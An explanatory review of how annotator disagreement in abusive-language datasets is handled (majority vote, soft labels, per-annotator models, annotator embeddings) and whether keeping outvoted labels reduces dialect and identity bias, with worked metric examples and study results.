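# Annotator disagreement in abusive-language detection, and whether modelling it reduces group bias

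## How abusive-language labels are made and where group bias enters

Abusive-language detection uses software to identify online posts that attack, threaten or demean people. Platforms use it to remove posts, rank them, or pass them to human moderators. Researchers study it under several names (hate speech, toxicity, offensive language, personal attacks) with overlapping but not identical definitions. Most classifiers learn from posts labelled by hand, and the people who label them, called annotators, often disagree. Dataset builders usually settle disagreements by vote and train only on the winning label.

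A growing number of researchers want to keep the labels that lose a majority vote, partly for accuracy and partly for fairness. If members of a minority group read certain posts differently from the other annotators, the vote will tend to erase their reading, and a classifier trained on the result will repeat the majority's mistakes about that group. The question is whether keeping the outvoted labels in the training data makes the classifier fairer to minority groups. Outvoted annotators may or may not belong to a minority group, and much of the evidence depends on how often they do.

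### From a post to a decision

One user might reply to another, "boy shut up, you a mess", either as an insult or as teasing between friends. Leaving out "are" after "you" is a feature of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak.

Comments have to be sampled before they can be labelled, and because abuse is rare, random samples contain little of it. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) found that only about 1% of comments drawn at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. To get enough examples, they added comments by users whom moderators had blocked for attacking others, and about 17% of those comments were attacks. Keyword searches are a more common solution. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) found that 73 of the 135 datasets they surveyed relied on them. With either method, the training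 data over-represent the kinds of talk that the keywords or moderators pick out.

A few people, commonly three, then read the reply. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people read each comment and asked them whether it contained "a personal attack or harassment". Suppose six of ten say yes and four say no. The post is then contested, meaning that its annotators did not all agree. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) measures such a split by the share of annotator pairs who disagree, which here is 24 of 45, or 53%. Dataset builders usually keep only the majority label, "abusive", and store it as a 1. The alternative is a soft label, the share of annotators who chose "abusive", which here is 0.6.

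Training adjusts the classifier until its scores on the labelled posts come close to their labels. The trained classifier then gives any new post a score between 0 and 1. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that with majority labels, this score estimates the probability that most annotators would call the post an attack, while with soft labels it estimates the share of annotators who would.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425, where the number of wrongly flagged comments roughly equals the number of missed attacks. At that threshold, the classifier caught 63% of attacks and flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. Among 100,000 random comments, about 900 would be attacks. The classifier would catch about 570 of them and also flag about 340 harmless comments. Because most comments are harmless, even this low error rate would make more than a third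 of its flags wrong, so it matters whose harmless comments are flagged.

### Why annotators vote, and what the vote discards

Majority voting became standard because it reduces careless errors. If three annotators each mislabel 20% of posts independently, the majority label is wrong on 10.4% of them; with five annotators, it is wrong on 5.8%. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, showed that this could be done cheaply. They collected ten labels per item from anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that the average of four non-experts matched one expert at rating the emotions in news headlines. On a task with a clear right answer, identifying which sense of "president" a paragraph used, the majority vote agreed with the experts on 99.4% of items, and the single mismatch turned out to be the experts' error.

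Careless labelling is also a problem in abuse data. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped 371 of their 1,228 participants for failing comprehension checks, although their results were similar with everyone included. For the DICES-350 dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the creators marked 19 of the raters as spammers.

That arithmetic holds only if annotators' errors are independent, though. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which is disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal, which is disagreement that arises because the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. Voting treats both the same way. If most of the people labelling a dataset don't know that "you a mess" can be affectionate, adding more annotators from the same pool makes the vote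 more likely to produce the wrong label.

Filters for bad annotators can lead to the same mistake. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested several standard filters on DICES-350 and on a survey of crowdworkers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in place. Most spammers had label patterns much like other annotators', and those who stood out tended to give one fixed answer rather than random ones. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators with such filters. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) likewise found that conventional models of annotator quality can lead researchers to mistake systematic disagreement for poor work.

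Majority voting can also make the labels inconsistent. Each post usually goes to a different handful of annotators, so, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) observes, the same phrase may be labelled hateful in one post and harmless in another because different annotators were in the majority. The disagreement that voting discards is also unevenly distributed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset, is between "hateful" and "merely offensive".

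Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets. When annotators disagreed, the creators used a simple majority in 48 datasets, brought in extra annotators from outside the original pool in 27, held meetings to resolve the disagreement in eight, and discarded the contested posts in nine. The creators of 78 of the 135 datasets report nothing about who the annotators were, so nobody can check whether the outvoted annotators came from the groups that the posts were by or about.

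Keeping the annotators' individual votes need not reduce accuracy. Wulczyn and colleagues' best classifier trained on soft labels, which preserve the split in votes, ranked an attack above a harmless comment 96.6% of the time. The same design trained on majority labels did so 95.9% of the time, even though both were scored against majority labels. They did not compare how the two kinds of label affected different groups.

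### Three biases that pull in different directions

"Group bias" in this field covers three failures, and they harm different people.

A classifier may flag harmless posts by one speaker group (the group the author belongs to) more often than harmless posts by others. The invented reply above is one such post. These errors harm AAE speakers when a platform removes their everyday posts.

A classifier may flag harmless posts because they mention an identity, whoever wrote them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Many harmless sentences containing "gay" or "homosexual" scored as high as toxic sentences about other identities.

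A classifier may also miss abuse aimed at a target group, the group that a post is about. Annotators' labels are one cause. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that people assigned more hate labels to posts about groups they considered competent, so attacks on groups seen as less competent are more likely to be labelled harmless.

A classifier that flags fewer posts will wrongly flag fewer by dialect speakers and people who mention their identity, but it will also miss more abuse. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports an example from the social network Gab. A model trained on majority labels caught 68.8% of hateful posts, and 49.5% of its flags were correct. A per-annotator model, which predicts each annotator's label separately and then takes a vote among the predictions, caught 60.0%, and 59.0% of its flags were correct. For every 1,000 hateful posts, harmless posts flagged fell from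 about 700 to about 415, while hateful posts missed rose from about 310 to 400. The per-annotator model had the better F1, the usual overall score, which combines the two percentages (59.5 against 57.3). Whether it was also fairer depends on whose posts were classified differently, and these figures are not broken down by group.

### Measures of bias and of agreement

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags. If it flags 120 of 1,000 harmless posts in AAE and 50 of 1,000 in standard American English, the rates are 12% and 5%, and the false positive rate gap is 7 percentage points. The same subtraction works for posts that mention an identity. When there are many identity terms, researchers often add up the absolute differences between each term's rate and the overall rate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) lists this sum as the false positive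 equality difference. If the overall rate is 5% and the rates for "gay" and "Muslim" are 12% and 9%, the sum is 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11.

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in recall, the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches. If it catches 120 of 200 abusive posts about women and 150 of 200 about men, recall is 60% and 75%, and the gap is 15 percentage points. The name comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which considers decisions such as loans and college admissions, where the positive decision is the one people want. In abuse detection the positive decision is a flag, so equal recall protects the targeted groups equally but does not protect speakers from being wrongly flagged. Hardt and colleagues call the stricter requirement, that both recall and false positive rates be equal, equalized odds. In a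 worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), two groups have recall of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4, so neither rate is equal.

Both gaps change with the threshold. To avoid choosing one, Borkan and colleagues built their measures on the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. They compute it on three different selections of posts. Suppose eight posts have these scores:

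| | Harmless posts | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Do not mention the group | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6 |

Subgroup AUC uses only the posts that mention the group. Both abusive posts score higher than both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the value is 1.0. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares abusive posts that do not mention the group with harmless posts that do. The abusive posts score 0.5 and 0.6 and the harmless ones 0.3 and 0.7, so two of the four pairs are in the right order and the value is 0.5. Any threshold low enough to flag either of these abusive posts will also flag the harmless post at 0.7. BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares abusive posts that mention the group with harmless posts that do not, and here it is 1.0. A low BPSN AUC suggests that the model will flag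 harmless posts that mention the group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests that it will miss abusive ones.

In simulations by Borkan and colleagues, shifting all of a group's scores upward cut BPSN to 0.76 and left BNSP at 1.0. Shifting them downward cut BNSP to 0.77 and left BPSN at 1.0. Subgroup AUC stayed at 1.0 both times, so it alone can fail to detect a large bias. *HateXplain* (2020) applies the same three measures to ten communities and uses a power mean to combine each measure's ten scores into one figure.

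Borkan and colleagues also compared the early version of Perspective with a later one. On template sentences, BPSN for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84. The developers had achieved this by adding harmless training examples that contained the affected words, without changing how they counted annotators' votes. On real short comments, scores did not improve for groups for which they had added no examples, such as Black and Asian people. Studies claiming that modelling disagreement reduces this kind of bias should therefore compare it with this simpler remedy.

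All of these measures assume that every test post is correctly labelled, which Borkan and colleagues call a significant assumption. In practice, the "correct" label is usually the majority's. If most annotators misread the invented reply as an attack, flagging it counts as a success, and a classifier that learned the minority's reading is marked wrong.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Suppose two annotators label ten posts. They agree that three are abusive and five are harmless, and disagree on two, so *D*ₒ is 2/10, or 0.2. Of the twenty labels, 8 are "abusive" and 12 are "harmless", so two drawn at random differ with probability (2 × 8 × 12)/(20 × 19), about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or 0.60.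 An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Social scientists conventionally want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. Wulczyn and colleagues got 0.45, in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse.

Alpha can be low even when annotators agree on most posts, because chance agreement is high when abuse is rare. If the two annotators had agreed that eight posts were harmless and split on the other two, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but alpha would be about −0.06. Alpha also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot distinguish careless labelling from a consistent difference between two groups of annotators.

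### Dialect bias in five Twitter datasets

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) provided early evidence that these datasets produce dialect bias, and Sap and colleagues reported a similar tendency the same year. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. The datasets' creators labelled the tweets in two of these (Waseem and Hovy; Golbeck and colleagues), activists in one (Waseem), and crowdworkers in the other two (an earlier dataset of Davidson's, and one by Founta and colleagues).

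They then ran the classifiers on a separate collection of tweets, sorted by a language model that linked word use to the census make-up of the places people tweeted from. The sorting gave 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was strongly associated with Black Americans, a stand-in for AAE, and 14.5 million by users whose language was associated with white Americans, a stand-in for standard American English. For each classifier, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and compared the share of each group's tweets that received each label.

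| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | Standard English tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 |
| Davidson and others | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 |
| Davidson and others | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 |
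| Founta and others | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 |
| Founta and others | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 |

Only the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy data ran clearly the other way, and that classifier hardly ever used it.

These ratios compare how often the classifiers flagged tweets. Davidson and colleagues had no true labels for the tweets, so they could not compute a false positive rate gap, and they concede that the two collections might differ in how much abuse they contain. As a partial check, they compared only tweets that shared a keyword. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. For example, the classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labelled 58% of these AAE tweets hate speech, compared with 65% of the others. Among tweets with "b*tch", the Founta classifier still applied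 the hate label 2.7 times as often to AAE tweets. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The figures come from simple 2019 classifiers, so they don't show how large the gap is in today's moderation systems.

Davidson and colleagues trace the bias to both the labelling and the sampling of the data. Annotators bring their own prejudices or lack context; 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta data were in Venezuela, and nobody had checked how that affected their judgements. A classifier trained on labels from activists still flagged AAE tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of other tweets. Some of the bias arises before labelling. A keyword search over-samples AAE when the keywords are common in it, which adds training examples in which the dialect and offensive words occur together. If annotators of every background agree that those examples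 are offensive, there are no outvoted labels to recover, but the classifier can still learn to associate the dialect with abuse.

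## Ways to train on disagreement instead of a majority label

Suppose three annotators read the reply "boy shut up, you a mess". Ann and Ben label it abusive, and Cal labels it harmless. The majority label is "abusive", and a classifier trained on it gets no information about the disagreement. Some alternatives keep only the two-to-one split. Others also record who gave each label, which takes more data and has had mixed results.

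### Soft labels

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one post with label *p* and score *q*, it is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

With the majority label, *p* is 1 and the loss is just −log *q*, which keeps shrinking as the score rises towards 1. With the soft label, *p* is 0.67 and the loss is smallest when the score is also 0.67. In natural logarithms, the losses for the reply are:

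| Score | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

Each training step moves the model's score *q* toward the label *p*, in proportion to *p* − *q*. If the reply currently scores 0.8, training on the majority label of 1 raises the score (1 − 0.8 = 0.2), while training on the soft label of 0.67 lowers it (0.67 − 0.8 = −0.13). The two labels are identical when annotators are unanimous, so soft labels change the target only for contested posts.

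Some researchers replace cross-entropy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It equals the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the labels (0.64 for the reply). Training doesn't change that quantity, so both losses give the same result.

The number of annotators limits how precise a soft label can be. Wulczyn and colleagues had ten labels per comment, so one that seven people called an attack got the label 0.7. Three annotators can produce only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If half of all annotators would call a post abusive, three chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time, and the soft label will then hide the disagreement just as the majority label does.

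### Repeated labelling

A simpler method treats each annotation as a separate training example. The reply appears three times, twice with the label 1 and once with 0, and its total loss is −2 log *q* − log(1 − *q*). This is three times the soft-label loss, so the best score is again 0.67. The main practical difference is that each post is weighted by its number of annotators, unless the developer corrects for this.

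Another version keeps one copy of each post and draws a new label for it on every pass through the data, so the reply is labelled "abusive" on about two passes in three. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the expected loss of this procedure equals the soft-label cross-entropy. This follows because the average of −log *q* over labels drawn in proportion to the votes is the vote-weighted sum that defines cross-entropy. The random draws add noise to each training step. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of this noise is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.22 for the reply and zero for a unanimous post.

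Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested both methods on 10,000 images for which the full spread of human labels is known. With all the labels, the two performed about equally well. With only five labels per image, random draws fit human judgements better (a cross-entropy of 0.560, against 0.586 for soft labels). All five repeated runs favoured random draws, but five runs are too few for the result to remain statistically significant after correcting for the study's twelve comparisons. The finding is worth checking on text, since abuse datasets often have only three to five labels per post.

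Neither soft labels nor repeated labelling records who cast which vote, so the training data would be the same if Ann had called the reply harmless and Cal had called it abusive.

### Soft labels as a second task

*Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) keeps the single label and adds the soft label as a second training target. Its network has two outputs that share most of their layers. The first predicts the single label, and the second predicts the share of annotators who chose each label. The loss is the sum of the two errors. If both outputs give the reply a probability of 0.9, the first contributes a cross-entropy of 0.11 and the second a KL divergence of 0.20. Only the first output supplies the final answer. The second is meant to improve the shared layers by reducing the penalty for errors on ambiguous items, which discourages the network from memorising them.

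Fornaciari and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which especially penalises probability placed on labels that few annotators chose. For the reply at 0.9, this divergence is 0.15. It would be infinite for a label that nobody chose, but they convert votes to shares with a function that never returns zero.

They tested the method on two tasks in which most items have a right answer: tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, and judging whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. Tagging accuracy rose from 85.7% to at most 86.8%. Stem accuracy rose from 73.6% to between 75.3% and 77.1%, depending on the loss function, but F1 fell with two of the three functions.

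The single labels in these datasets did not come from the same votes as the soft labels, so the two-output network might have improved only because it had a second source of information. As a control, Fornaciari and colleagues trained the first output on the majority vote instead. Accuracy still improved on both tasks, but F1 on stems fell with all three loss functions. The results suggest that label shares can help a network generalise even where disagreement is mostly about hard cases. They are weak evidence about abuse detection, where annotators may disagree because they hold different standards.

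### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* describes the per-annotator model that much later work builds on or tests against. Its main dataset, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 posts, each with labels from at least three of 18 annotators. The model works in four steps:

1. A shared encoder, the language model BERT, turns the post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Eighteen small output layers, called heads, each turn that list into the probability that one particular annotator would call the post hateful.
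3. The loss adds up the cross-entropies for the annotators who labelled the post and skips everyone else. For the reply it is −log *q*(Ann) − log *q*(Ben) − log(1 − *q*(Cal)), and the other 15 heads contribute nothing. The shared encoder learns from every label, whoever gave it.
4. For a new post, all 18 heads give a verdict, and the majority of those verdicts is the model's answer.

The loss for separate annotator heads can fall to zero on a contested post, but the soft-label loss cannot. A soft-label classifier must fit all three votes with one score, and the best compromise is 0.67. Separate heads can score the reply near 1 for Ann and Ben and near 0 for Cal, if Cal's other labels show a pattern the model can learn.

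The fourth step also allows the model to overturn a majority label. If most of the 15 annotators who never saw the reply have labelled similar posts as Cal would, their heads will outvote Ann's and Ben's. The result depends on the whole annotator pool rather than just the three people who were assigned the post.

*Dealing with Disagreements* compares this design, separate heads on a shared encoder, with two others. Training 18 entirely separate classifiers took 158 minutes per run, against 22 for the shared encoder, and gave an F1 of 53.5, well below the majority-label classifier's 57.3. Each separate classifier is trained only on the posts its annotator labelled, and some annotators labelled few. A single output layer with 18 scores gave an F1 of 56.9, against 59.5 for separate heads. The single layer and the separate heads can represent almost exactly the same functions, so the gap between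 them probably comes from details of training. Separate heads beat majority labels by about the same amount, which is a reason to be cautious about both gaps.

Each annotator's head needs enough labels to learn from. On a set of Reddit comments labelled for six emotions by 82 annotators, the per-annotator model outperformed the majority-label classifier on only two emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had given fewer than 1,000 labels, and some had no positive examples for certain emotions. With only the 53 most active annotators, the per-annotator model scored higher on four of the six emotions, though the score ranges still overlapped.

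Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, had worse results. They built a model with a shared encoder and a separate output head for each annotator, for four datasets of hateful, sexist, abusive and offensive text. On all four, it scored below a BERT classifier with a single output. This was predictable for one dataset of tweets, whose 819 annotators gave 66 labels each on average and in some cases only one. The failure was less predictable for a dataset of Arabic tweets labelled for sexism, because all three annotators, who described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, labelled every tweet. The per-annotator model's F1 on that dataset was 0.58, against 0.78 for the single-output classifier. Vitsakis and colleagues suggest that 657 training tweets were too few, and that the heads may have given the shared encoder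 conflicting training signals.

Annotators' own inconsistency also limits what a head can learn. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### Annotator embeddings

Large crowdsourced datasets can have thousands of annotators with a few dozen labels each, too few to train a head for everyone. An alternative is to give the model a description of the annotator as an extra input. The description is an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns or computes from the annotator's past labels. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as

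*p*(label | post, annotator) = softmax(φ(*h*, *e*)),

where *h* is the encoded post, *e* is the annotator's embedding, φ is a learned function that combines them, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. The loss for the reply has the same three terms as before, one each for Ann, Ben and Cal. But all three scores now come from one output layer, and they differ only because the embeddings do. An annotator with twenty labels can therefore benefit from what that layer has learned from everyone else.

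*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2023) compares two kinds of annotator embedding. The first is a list of numbers learned separately for each annotator. The second averages learned embeddings of the labels that the annotator gave to other posts. If Cal called 30 other posts harmless and 10 abusive, Cal's embedding is three-quarters the "harmless" embedding and one-quarter the "abusive" one. This kind has no separate parameters for each annotator. The model multiplies either kind of embedding by a weight that depends on the text, so the annotator's identity can matter more for some posts than others.

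They measured how often the model correctly predicted an individual annotator's label. On the tweets labelled by 819 annotators, embeddings of past labels raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across six language models. The smaller BERT's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.1% to 76.7%. The gain was far larger on texts labelled for sentiment, where the same BERT with both embeddings rose from 47.1% to 64.6%.

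These gains apply to annotators whose earlier labels the model has seen. When Deng and colleagues put different people in the training and test sets, accuracy on the tweets was 74.9% without embeddings and 73.6% to 74.2% with them. On sentiment, it fell from 43.9% without embeddings to between 37.0% and 40.8% with them. So an embedding can capture how a dataset's own annotators label, but it doesn't necessarily help with readers outside that pool. Jury learning, a related approach, adds demographic information so that a developer can choose whose simulated votes count.

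*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique from recommender systems. The technique infers the topics in a collection of posts and describes each annotator by an embedding of ten numbers, which represent how readily that person labels posts on each topic as hateful. For training, Yin and colleagues split every contested post into two copies, one for each label. If Ann and Ben labelled a reply hateful and Cal did not, one copy would carry the average of Ann's and Ben's embeddings and the word "hate", and the other would carry Cal's embedding and the word "not". At test time, the model receives the post and the embeddings of the people who labelled it, without either word, and predicts their combined label. On a live platform, nobody has labelled a new post yet, so the developer would have to choose whose embeddings to supply.

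Yin and colleagues report that the model beat ordinary BERT, most clearly on hateful posts and on posts that annotators disagreed on. In the Reddit test set, annotators disagreed on 170 of 1,231 posts, including all 102 labelled "misogynistic". Better results on contested posts may therefore just reflect better detection of misogyny. The second dataset had only one annotator per post, so it recorded no disagreement for the model to learn from.

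### Effects on accuracy

Wulczyn and colleagues found a small advantage for soft labels on Wikipedia comments with all four classifiers they trained. They reported both AUC and the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of comments by score matches their ranking by the share of annotators who saw an attack. A perfect match is 100.

| Classifier | AUC, majority labels | AUC, soft labels | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, soft labels |
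|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression on letter sequences | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network on words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network on letter sequences | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

The large gains in Spearman correlation are unsurprising, since a classifier with majority labels is not trained on the shares it has to rank. The reason for the improvement in AUC is less obvious. A comment that six of ten people call an attack is probably a less typical example than one that all ten do, and only the soft label distinguishes the two. But the AUC gains are at most 0.9 points, and the best classifier on letter sequences with majority labels already had little room to improve.

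A much larger study, *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022), found even less benefit from training on disagreement. It used about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million labels from Twitter's own annotators, usually five per tweet. The task was to find "marginally abusive" tweets, which a platform might stop recommending without removing them. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of flags are correct as the classifier catches more abuse. It was 0.685 for majority vote, and 0.676 and 0.682 for two kinds of per-annotator model. These methods did not differ significantly over three runs.

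They also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes that every post has one true label and estimates each annotator's error rate from the agreement between annotators' labels. If it started from even odds and estimated that Ann and Ben were 70% accurate and Cal 95%, it would put the probability that the reply is abusive at 22%. It scored 0.686, no better than a simple vote. It can also treat a consistent dissenter as a careless annotator and give them even less weight than an ordinary vote would, a risk that *NUTMEG* found in models of annotator quality.

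Shin and Schoenauer Sebag tuned every method's training settings and found that per-annotator models lost their apparent advantage over majority vote. They concluded that per-annotator models were more prone to overfitting. Studies that compare a new model with an untuned baseline may therefore overstate the benefit. The tuning could also choose soft labels over hard ones, so the strong "majority vote" baseline may have been trained on the share of annotators who chose each label.

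In a direct comparison by Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, soft labels raised the baseline score from 0.681 to 0.683. They recommend soft labels on that basis, and also recommend leaving out the annotators who gave the fewest labels. Training on 80% of the tweets worked about as well as training on all of them, so individual labels might add more where data are scarce. They did not measure bias, which they leave for future work.

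Evidence from images suggests that soft labels help more when items are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of correcting wrong labels from that of using label shares. On ambiguous images, label shares added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy over corrected labels alone. Abuse datasets with many contested posts might benefit in the same way, although an image that could show either of two digits is ambiguous in a different way from a joke that two communities read differently.

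Whether it pays to model individuals also depends on knowing who they are. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, compared a soft-label BERT classifier with two systems that combine separate models of individual annotations, one made of BERT models and the other of versions of Llama 2, a larger language model. The figures are cross-entropies against the annotators' label shares, so lower is better:

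| Method | Hate-speech tweets, anonymous annotators | Abusive conversations, identified annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Combined BERT models | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Combined Llama 2 models | 1.24 | 0.62 |

Five of 20 anonymous annotators labelled each tweet, so no model could learn one person's habits. For the conversations, the researchers knew which of eight annotators gave each label, and modelling the annotators separately worked better. The conversation dataset was also smaller, with only 2,501 training examples, and the soft-label classifier overfitted them.

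### Effects on uncertainty

The case for keeping disagreement is stronger when a platform wants to know which decisions are doubtful, because classifiers trained on hard labels tend to give confident scores even to contested items. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives one example from each of three datasets. In these examples, predictions had roughly the same spread as the human labels after soft-label training, but were concentrated on a single answer after hard-label training.

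Per-annotator models offer another measure, the variance of the heads' predictions. If 12 of 18 heads label a post hateful, the variance is 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, this variance matched real annotator disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's confidence did. It averaged 0.049 when the model's prediction matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. A moderation team could use it to send doubtful posts to a person. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement on each post did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so separate heads are unnecessary for finding contested posts, though they are useful for predicting who will object.

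On Gab, the per-annotator model raised fewer false alarms than the majority-label model but missed more hate. In the same analysis, the two models classified 1,945 posts differently, and about 1,130 of these were false alarms that the per-annotator model avoided. Most of those 1,130 posts contained slurs, names of social groups or similar terms, but the roughly 240 false alarms that only the per-annotator model raised often named social groups too. Raising the majority-label model's threshold would also have removed some false alarms, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference this would account for.

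### Scoring a model when annotators disagree

If two of three annotators find a post abusive, the usual evaluation counts "abusive" as the correct answer but has no way to score a prediction of 67%. A series of research contests called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) has tried to provide a way to score such predictions. The organisers release datasets with every annotator's label, and teams compete to predict the labels on unseen posts.

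*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie et al., 2023) describes the second edition, which dealt entirely with hateful, sexist, abusive and offensive language. Thirty teams submitted predictions, and the organisers ranked them by cross-entropy against the soft labels. They also computed F1 against the majority label for 14 of the best submissions, and it fell sharply as annotator agreement fell. On posts where annotators split between 40–60 and 60–40, the systems' single answer was wrong 46% of the time. This error rate is close to chance, as expected when a different set of annotators could easily have reversed the majority.

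The two best-ranked teams trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst. Two teams that used per-annotator heads had very different scores, so implementation mattered as much as the choice of method. None of the seven best teams published a paper, so the reasons for their success are unclear.

Cross-entropy turned out to be a poor evaluation measure. Its lowest possible value depends on how much the annotators disagreed, so scores on different datasets are not comparable. It can also give different scores to predictions that are equally far from the soft label. If one model gives the reply a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.34, both are about 0.32 away from the soft label of 0.67, but their cross-entropies are 1.54 and 0.86. The second model gets the lower, and therefore better, score even though it disagrees with the majority label.

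The third and latest edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), replaced cross-entropy with distance measures. For yes-or-no labels it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. Both models in the example get 0.65, and a perfect prediction gets 0. For ratings on a scale it used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 2 instead of 1 is penalised less than predicting 6.

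They also added a second task, predicting each annotator's own label. A model might predict that Ann and Cal would call the reply abusive and that Ben would not. Its predicted share of 0.67 matches the soft label exactly, yet it is wrong about two of the three annotators. After the 2023 contest, Vitsakis and colleagues had argued that measures based on label shares undervalue models of individual perspectives, and that these models are preferable because they let decision-makers amplify minority views. Scoring each annotator separately partly addresses that complaint. A model that predicts the majority well and one dissenter badly would still have a low error rate, because every annotator's label counts equally.

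Fifteen teams entered in 2025. Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. Its developers trained a large language model on the contest data, then prompted it with as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit to predict that annotator's next label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which took a similar approach with ten examples per annotator. All three leading teams predicted individual labels first and then combined them to estimate the share of annotators choosing each label, which suggests that modelling individuals can help even when only the spread of labels matters. Opt-ICL's developers found that an annotator's past labels helped greatly and that demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, got better results by including annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

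On the one dataset with yes-or-no labels, where annotators judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic, Opt-ICL did only modestly better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. It mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Fine-tuned BERT models did best on two small datasets with only four annotators each, who had also written explanations of their labels.

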